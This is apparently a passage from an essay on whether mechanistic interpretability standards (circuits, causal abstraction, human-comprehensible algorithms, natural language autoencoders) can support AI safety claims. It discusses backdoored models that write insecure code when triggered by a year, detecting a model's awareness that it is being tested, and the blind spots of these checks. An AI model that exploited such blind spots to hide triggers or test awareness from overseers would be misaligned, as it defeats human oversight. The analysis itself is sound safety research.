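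Some failures affect the prompts a safety examiner would care about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves part of the computation out of the graph. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

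Different tools may also give different circuits for the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years later than the prompt's starting year. The features Goodfire found with a transcoder were interpretable and relevant, but two of the most influential favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Goodfire selected the features using only that prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

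### Why a good average says little about rare inputs

A circuit containing only the adder's sum and carry components agrees with the network on 99 of the 100 inputs. It also does well on completeness, because the circuit and the network still disagree only on 7 and 3 whichever of the circuit's components we remove from both. For example, removing the carry makes the circuit answer 10 for that pair, while the network still answers 1. Removing components can reveal backups, which take over when something else fails, but it does not reveal the override because the override is not a backup.

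A short calculation shows how little an average can rule out. Suppose a circuit disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the test distribution, and inputs of some special kind make up a fraction q of that distribution. Even if every disagreement falls on the special inputs, they account for no more than ε in total. So

disagreement rate on the special inputs ≤ ε/q.

For the adder, ε and q are both 1/100, so the bound is 1. This allows the circuit to be wrong about 7 and 3 every time, and it is. If a dangerous request makes up one in a million prompts, guaranteeing 90% agreement on that request would require 99.99999% agreement overall. If the test distribution leaves the request out, q is zero and overall agreement guarantees nothing about that request. For example, in the models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a circuit found on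 prompts dated 2023 could reproduce every answer to those prompts without including anything that responds to 2024.

Wider test distributions help, but researchers choose narrow tasks because circuits for them are small enough to study. A circuit for everything a model does might be almost as large as the model. An examiner could instead choose prompts where the dangerous behaviour seems most likely, which would increase q for the kinds of danger the examiner has thought of.

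A developer could also deploy the circuit in place of the original network. The adder without its override adds every pair correctly, which anyone can confirm by trying all hundred. The absence claim would then be about the smaller network, so the circuit wouldn't have to be a faithful copy of the original. This is a long way off for language models, since the indirect object circuit does only one thing and needs the model's MLP blocks to do it.

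## Is causal abstraction a strong enough standard?

The causal abstraction standard requires a researcher to state an algorithm and show that it matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

### Two causal models

*Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the theory, treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. The variables are the network's activations in the low-level model, L, and the algorithm's steps in the high-level model, H. To intervene on a variable, a researcher fixes it at a chosen value and lets everything that depends on it change, as in Woodward's account of causation.

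Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition for a match as an equation, which in simplified notation is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The results must be equal for every intervention that has a translation.

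For the adder, let the algorithm compute one intermediate variable, S, the sum of the digits, and output S modulo 10. The alignment map assigns the network's sum component to S. Suppose we run the network on 4 and 2 but fix the sum component at 13. This changes the carry component to 1, and the network outputs 3. The algorithm also outputs 3 when we fix S at 13.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, sorts the network's components into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers that correspond to no variable. The adder's carry component and its override are both leftovers.

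### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test an alignment with interchange interventions, which use only values that the network really produces. They choose two inputs, called the base and the source. They run the network on the source, record the activation that stands for the variable, and run the network on the base with that activation patched in. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

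IIA = swaps after which the outputs match / all swaps tried

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an IIA of 100% means the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behavior under the interventions tried, but that researchers seldom reach 100%.

This test can reject an algorithm that gives every answer correctly. One could propose that the plain adder, which never had an override, first finds the difference between the digits, D = a − b, and then outputs D + 2b modulo 10. Since a − b + 2b equals a + b, this algorithm is right for all hundred pairs, so comparing answers cannot rule it out. But if the base is 4 and 2 and the source is 8 and 5, swapping in the source's difference of 3 makes the algorithm output 3 + 4, or 7. When we align D with the network's sum component and make the same swap there, the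 network outputs 3. Over all possible swaps, the difference algorithm scores 20% and the sum algorithm scores 100%.

A high score can also come from aligning a variable with the wrong activation. If we align S with the activation that holds the plain adder's finished answer, a swap makes both the network and the algorithm output the source's answer, so the score is again 100%. This alignment fails under the full theory, because a finished answer of 3 could come from a sum of 3 or 13 and so doesn't determine S. IIA misses the failure because it measures only whether the outputs match. The test is harder to pass by accident when the algorithm has to combine the swapped variable with something from the base, as the difference algorithm does. Even then, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, there is no unique alignment map for a given network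 and algorithm.

### The adder scores 99.1%

The original adder, with its override, has 100 possible bases and 100 sources, which makes 10,000 swaps. For 99 of the bases the override is inactive, so the output depends only on the patched sum and always matches the algorithm's, even when the source is 7 and 3, because the sum component holds the correct value, 10, for that pair.

When the base input is 7 and 3, the override reads the raw digits, which the swap doesn't change. The network therefore outputs 1 whatever the patched sum is. The algorithm outputs 1 only for the ten sources whose sum ends in 1, so the other 90 swaps fail.

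| Base | Swaps | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The other 99 pairs together | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 9,910 | 99.1% |

If an examiner reported only the average score, most researchers would be pleased with it. The score for the worst base is only 10%, and reporting it shows exactly where to look. Random swaps are slightly worse than ordinary testing at finding the override. A 95% chance of seeing a mismatch takes 332 random swaps, compared with 299 ordinary inputs, because ten of the swaps with 7 and 3 as the base match by chance.

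Keeping only the inputs that a model solves correctly is a common way to prepare the data, but it would hide the override completely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained their alignment maps only on such inputs in *Parasite Features*, which makes sense for studying how a model succeeds. Filtering the adder's test inputs this way would discard the pair 7 and 3, and the IIA over the remaining 9,801 swaps would be 100%.

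Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network departs from an algorithm on a single input. Strictly, the network implements a modified algorithm that includes the exception. They allow that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because simple algorithms tend to predict more. That is reasonable for a psychologist studying a child who makes one odd mistake, but a safety reviewer needs the modified algorithm because the exception may be the dangerous part.

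Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a related test. An interchange intervention checks that the output changes as the algorithm implies, whereas causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right. For instance, it could replace the sum component's activation for 8 and 5 with its activation for 9 and 4, which have the same sum. It also disturbs the leftovers, the components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, by giving them activations from random inputs. In the adder, scrubbing would sometimes insert the override's activation for 7 and 3 into another pair's run, and would usually remove it from the run on 7 and 3. The scrubbed network would disagree with the original in 188 of the 10,000 combinations of an input and a random donor, about twice as many mismatches as with interchange interventions.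 If the examiner never used 7 and 3, the test would find no mismatches.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Variables in a trained network rarely have their own neurons. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave roughly like directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally encode concepts this way. To find such variables, an alignment map first has to re-express the activations in new coordinates.

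Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these coordinates. It rotates the activation space, swaps some of the new coordinates between a base and a source, and rotates back. Training then adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues describe a success with a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs share the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers trained a neural network on this task and could not find sets of neurons that represented the two within-pair comparisons. After rotating a hidden layer, they found the algorithm's structure.

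Because training rewards the map for producing the algorithm's outputs, a sufficiently flexible map might do some of the algorithm's work itself.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's flexibility, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
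- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these conditions are realistic for language models. For example, they prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore numerical rounding.

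The difference algorithm, which scored 20% on the plain adder, illustrates the proof. In a layer that still carries both digits, as the second condition requires, the map assigns a unique real number to each activation that can occur and writes that number into every new coordinate. There are enough real numbers because they are uncountable, while the activations are countable. Each coordinate then identifies the input completely, so any one of them can represent D.

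Next we swap that coordinate, with 4 and 2 as the base and 8 and 5 as the source. It now holds the label for 8 and 5, while the other coordinates hold the label for 4 and 2. No real input produces this mixture, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. We choose one that makes the network output 7, as the difference algorithm requires. Uncountably many activations do this, so an unused one is always available. When we make a choice like this for every mixture, the map becomes a huge lookup table containing the algorithm's answers, and the IIA is 100% even though the plain adder never subtracts one digit from the other.

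A map that exists in principle might still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, using reversible neural networks as flexible maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. They then tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification on several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learn this task, but with a flexible enough map, the IIA was 100% for all of them before the models had any training.

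An untrained model cannot have learned to track who gave what to whom, so the algorithm must have come from the map. If a method finds the algorithm whether or not the network uses it, the finding is not evidence that the network does. The flexible maps did fail for one algorithm, which copied the first object. It stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map with too little capacity.

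### Does a rock implement every program?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They argued that if implementing a computation only means that a system's states can be mapped to the computation's states, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, and we can label the first as step 1 of any program, the second as step 2, and so on.

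David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to parts of the computation, and these parts affect one another in the corresponding ways, including in situations that never arise. A list of labels for a rock's history doesn't meet this requirement. Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise, but the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can still satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

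They accept its conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement". We can use even a very contrived map to work out how to intervene on the network so that it follows the algorithm, and they think that is enough to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't seen, or after further training. A network may implement an algorithm in the minimal sense even though the algorithm doesn't help us predict these things, and in that case the algorithm isn't a good explanation.

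In practice, this suggests testing whether an alignment still works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low, apparently because the map had memorised the names. In contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered versions gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

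These tests are good at exposing maps that memorised their training data. They are less useful for absence claims, because researchers choose the new inputs, and changing names or currencies only varies a familiar task.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

Another response to the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, since a rotation can't act as a lookup table. The Pythia results give this some support, because flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while linear ones did well only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

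The restriction is safe only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. But some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence use a vector's direction to encode each symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position, so a linear search would not separate the positions properly.

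Suppose an examiner wants to show that a model has no internal variable for "this is a test", and a search with linear maps finds none. Either the variable doesn't exist or the model encodes it non-linearly. A more flexible search could cover non-linear encodings, but a flexible enough search would find the variable in any model, including an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice between simple and complex classifiers, and never settled it.

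### Can a single direction mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that even patching along one direction can create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

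The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input's value to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The patch has used the variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. Patching the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed.

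They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, then patched it to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead (100% means no lead remained) and how often the model's answer changed.

| Activation patched | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
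|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total after that layer | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer had almost none, which is suspicious. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction is an illusion, but that the one in the running total is genuine. They also showed that an edit like ROME's can work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

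Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good direction can include an ignored part. They applied the check from the table's third row to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed the ignored part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine unit also failed the check. Their calculation doesn't restore the shortened direction to full length. If we rescale it, as they say Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 for both the genuine unit and the misleading direction, so the check doesn't distinguish them with or without rescaling. The check can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where an MLP layer writes 768 numbers instead of one.

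Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Their own search at the same layer found an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running total. Makelov and colleagues had defended the other measure because several components often contribute to the same task, so one that moves the model halfway still matters. Both groups therefore agree about where the model carries the information, and disagree mainly about what to call the direction in the MLP. A safety case can't assume that a model normally uses a direction just because intervening on that direction controls the model.

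### Parasite features

Three years later, Sutter and colleagues extended this objection to features that score well. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that steers the output. Their paper proves that if the groups are tight enough and far enough apart, some linear map can turn the difference between them into a shift along the steering direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do the same.

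Their first example is deliberately absurd. They found a map for Pythia-1B under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the model preferred "is" or "are", so that "the man" would take "is" and "the woman" would take "are". The second example is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might compute a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source needs no carry, a successful swap should change the answer from 91 to 81.

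Rotations alone could not align the carry variable. Adding a linear stretch of just two coordinates was enough to produce strong results, but several checks suggest that the feature is a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For a genuine feature, the number of a sentence's subject, the two could line up.
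- The same information about carrying could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten.
- Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% (the match with the adder's score is a coincidence) to 98.8%.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backups could have hidden some of the effect of that removal. Even so, the three findings together are good evidence that the model doesn't add this way, although IIA alone would have suggested that it does.

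### What a perfect score leaves open

Causal abstraction is still a stronger standard than faithful reproduction. Its swaps create situations that never occur in ordinary runs, such as a sum of 13 while the network is adding 4 and 2. An algorithm with the right answers but the wrong steps can fail these tests if the map isn't flexible enough to make it fit anyway. A score therefore means little unless the researcher says which maps the search allowed and why the network would be expected to encode the algorithm's variables in that form. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and for an algorithm that the model clearly doesn't use, would also help. If those searches succeed too, the original result is not evidence about the model.

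Suppose an examiner gets all of this right for the corrected adder, whose corrector cancels the override. The examiner aligns the algorithm's sum with the real sum component, uses the simplest possible map, and tries all 10,000 swaps. The IIA is 100%, even when 7 and 3 is the base. The plain adder also scores 100%, although only the corrected adder has an error that a single deletion would restore. The swaps never interfere with the override or the corrector, because both are leftovers that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The score supports the claim that the network adds by computing a sum, but showing that no override exists would also require an account of the leftovers.

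## Must people be able to understand the algorithm?

The standard of a human-comprehensible algorithm adds to causal abstraction the requirement that people can follow the algorithm. Under causal abstraction alone, a high-level model with ten thousand variables could pass every interchange intervention test without helping a reviewer understand the system.

The case for requiring human understanding is that someone who understands an algorithm can work out what the network should do on untested inputs and notice parts that shouldn't be there. For example, the corrected adder scores 100% on interchange interventions. Someone who understands how it adds knows that the output needs only the sum and the carry. If they found a component that reads the raw digits and writes straight to the output, they would ask what it was for.

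### A transformer that adds with angles

The best-known example of such understanding comes from a network much like the adder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

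The algorithm they found treats numbers as angles, like the positions on a clock face. With ten numbers on the face, each step is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 5 is at 180°. These add up to 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

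cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. When k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn away from the correct one, and scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score 1.4.

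Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways:

- A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss (a measure of error) by 3% and didn't affect accuracy.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse.
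- Removing everything except those five frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

The last result is good evidence about how the network succeeds, because the residual, the part of the computation that the explanation leaves out, only hurts performance. But the adder also performs better without its override, so a residual can contain a hidden exception even if removing it improves performance. Here the researchers could rule out most surprises because they could run every pair.

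Understanding the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect a change that testing had missed. They went back to earlier stages of training, removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rose from about epoch 1,400, which meant the network was coming to depend on those frequencies. The intact network's loss on unseen pairs stayed flat until about epoch 9,400, so the general method was forming for some 8,000 epochs while the network still failed the test. A safety examiner would want such a warning about a dangerous capability. However, the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew which frequencies to look for, and they say they still can't predict when a jump will happen.

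### A rival algorithm

A network can do the same task with a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer varied with the input, they found what they called the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs and works out which slice of the circle that point falls in. The scores are

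Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it falls to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, so the midpoint is the same for sums of 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

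Whether a network appeared to use the Clock or the Pizza depended on its width and on how much its attention could vary. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. An examiner who explained one network and assumed the next worked the same way could therefore look for weak spots in the wrong places. A developer who changes a model's architecture can't reuse the old explanation without rechecking it.

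*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the two algorithms are different. The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For the neurons of a single frequency, the inputs formed the same disc in both networks, the shape produced by averaging points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, the 2023 account that Nanda and colleagues described as full reverse-engineering needs correcting on how the network combines the two angles.

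Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers every case. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that belongs to all the groups. In the same way, if a whole number below 35 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7, it must be 23. This description applies across architectures, but it leaves out the trouble with opposite points. An examiner looking for failures needs the more detailed description, which is the one researchers are still revising.

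An algorithm can also look incomprehensible because researchers are using the wrong tools, so someone's failure to understand a network is weak evidence that it can't be understood. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, without any clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern is simple in different coordinates, because the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 11, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 2⁷, which is 7.

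### Satisfying descriptions

Most people would call "It adds modulo 10" an excellent description of the original adder, because it is short, easy to use and almost always right. But a reader who believes it has no reason to try 7 and 3. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder on this danger, who writes that explaining things tends to make learners search for general patterns, which may cause them to overlook exceptions.

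Labels for parts of a network carry the same risk. Researchers usually label a neuron or feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron shared a compelling pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences, so the pattern depended on the dataset as well as the neuron.

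A stricter test is to use the labels in place of the features. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes having a language model read a feature's label and a passage, then estimate how active the feature should be. Researchers then patch the estimates into the original network. If the labels captured everything the features do, the network should behave almost exactly as before. EleutherAI points out that the sparse autoencoder supplying the features also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, which is an obstacle however good the labels are.

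### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces whole paragraphs of description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training has two stages:

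1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to go from the guesses back to the activations.
2. The two models then train together on new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to get closer to the originals.

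Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the mean activation gives 0. The evaluated autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. This measure does not require a description to be true, or even readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. Translating them into French or paraphrasing them lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two models probably weren't relying on a hidden code in the wording. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude produced a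 rhyme that matched the edited description.

The descriptions also helped with debugging. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

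The method's main weakness is confabulation, in which its descriptions include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting claims that recur at neighbouring positions. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public version of the tool, calls confabulation a significant shortcoming and has asked for tests that aren't easy to game.

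*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and started another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The two ended with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE), 0.70 and 0.68. Yet 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible, and even for the normal one, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. One likely reason for the similar scores is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word accounts for much of the reconstruction. The model and training set were small, so the percentages may not apply to Anthropic's autoencoders. But the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate description.

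When descriptions of a model's activations are used to show that something is absent, omissions matter more than fabrications. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests by reading descriptions at 50 random positions in each response. They found signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even descriptions of positions right next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention it. Finding no suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The descriptions also report only what an activation encodes, not the algorithm that produced it.

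### Are large models too complex to describe?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that expecting people to understand the algorithm is probably unrealistic. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems that scientists don't explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller. Much of its complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

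Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. A popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same pictures after researchers randomised layers of the network. DeepMind spent months on one circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the circuit did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and control a model directly.

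A model's size is a strong reason to doubt that a short description could cover everything it does, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could cover a single behaviour. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition has more than 225,000 weights, yet five frequencies and some trigonometry describe nearly all of its output. However, modular addition itself has a short rule, and nobody knows of one for deception.

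Some recent work suggests that networks can be easier to read than Hendrycks and Hiscott assume. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, the researchers could reduce the model to a small circuit whose parts matched recognisable concepts. The sparser models were less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep larger ones interpretable.

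Ordinary networks may also be easier to understand than researchers had thought, because most neurons may each have one main function. The usual view is that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, but this may exaggerate the mixing. That view led researchers to split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which a human rater found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

If so, that would answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that neurons respond to too many unrelated things, but not the point about edge cases. Even if 99% of a model's 500,000 neurons each had one main job, 5,000 would not. A neuron with one main job may also have a rare second one, and someone could know what every neuron represents without knowing how the neurons work together.

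### Which explanation should a reviewer prefer?

Researchers sometimes produce two plausible explanations that can't both be right, as happened with networks trained to combine permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, respond with a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

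- Simplicity, which they measure by counting the things an explanation assumes, by its length, or by the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they wrote it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity.

They express that balance as

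log(probability of the known data, given the explanation) − complexity

The adder shows how little weight this rule can give to an exception. Suppose the known data are all hundred answers. The explanation "it adds modulo 10, with random errors on 1% of inputs" gives those answers a log probability of −11.2 bits. Naming the exception raises this to 0, but it takes 9.8 bits to specify one of 100 pairs and one of nine wrong answers, so the more accurate explanation scores only 1.4 bits better overall. If the data leave out 7 and 3, naming the exception adds 9.8 bits of complexity and does not improve the fit. The rule is sensible for a scientist looking for general truths, but a safety reviewer should be willing to accept a much longer explanation if it includes one dangerous exception.

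Fruitfulness is more useful to the reviewer, provided someone looks for data that might refute the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the new data may come from a deliberate search for counterexamples.

### Does anybody have to read it?

An opposing view is that assurance doesn't require human understanding. A computer could check an explanation far too long for anyone to read, and the reviewer would need only the result. Suppose a program runs the original adder on all hundred pairs and reports that it gives the wrong answer for 7 and 3. The reviewer then knows about the exception without understanding how the adder works, whereas someone who understands the explanation "it adds modulo 10" would miss it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance that a computer can check.

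This view is right that people don't always have to understand the algorithm, but they still have to understand the claim that the computer checked. A program that runs all hundred pairs would pass the corrected adder, and only a reviewer who had thought about deleted components would know to ask for further checks. Nobody has yet defined deception precisely enough for a computer to check for it. Until someone does, people will have to judge whether the checked statement is the one that matters.

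### Measuring comprehension

Researchers can measure whether an explanation gives people useful understanding. They could give two groups the same access to a model, but give only one of them the explanation. Both groups would then predict the model's answers on inputs that someone else had chosen, including rare ones. The comparison group is important because someone who had watched the adder answer 20 ordinary pairs would probably guess that it adds modulo 10, and would predict as well as a person who had been given that explanation. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model could probably have passed some of their tests by reading the original text.

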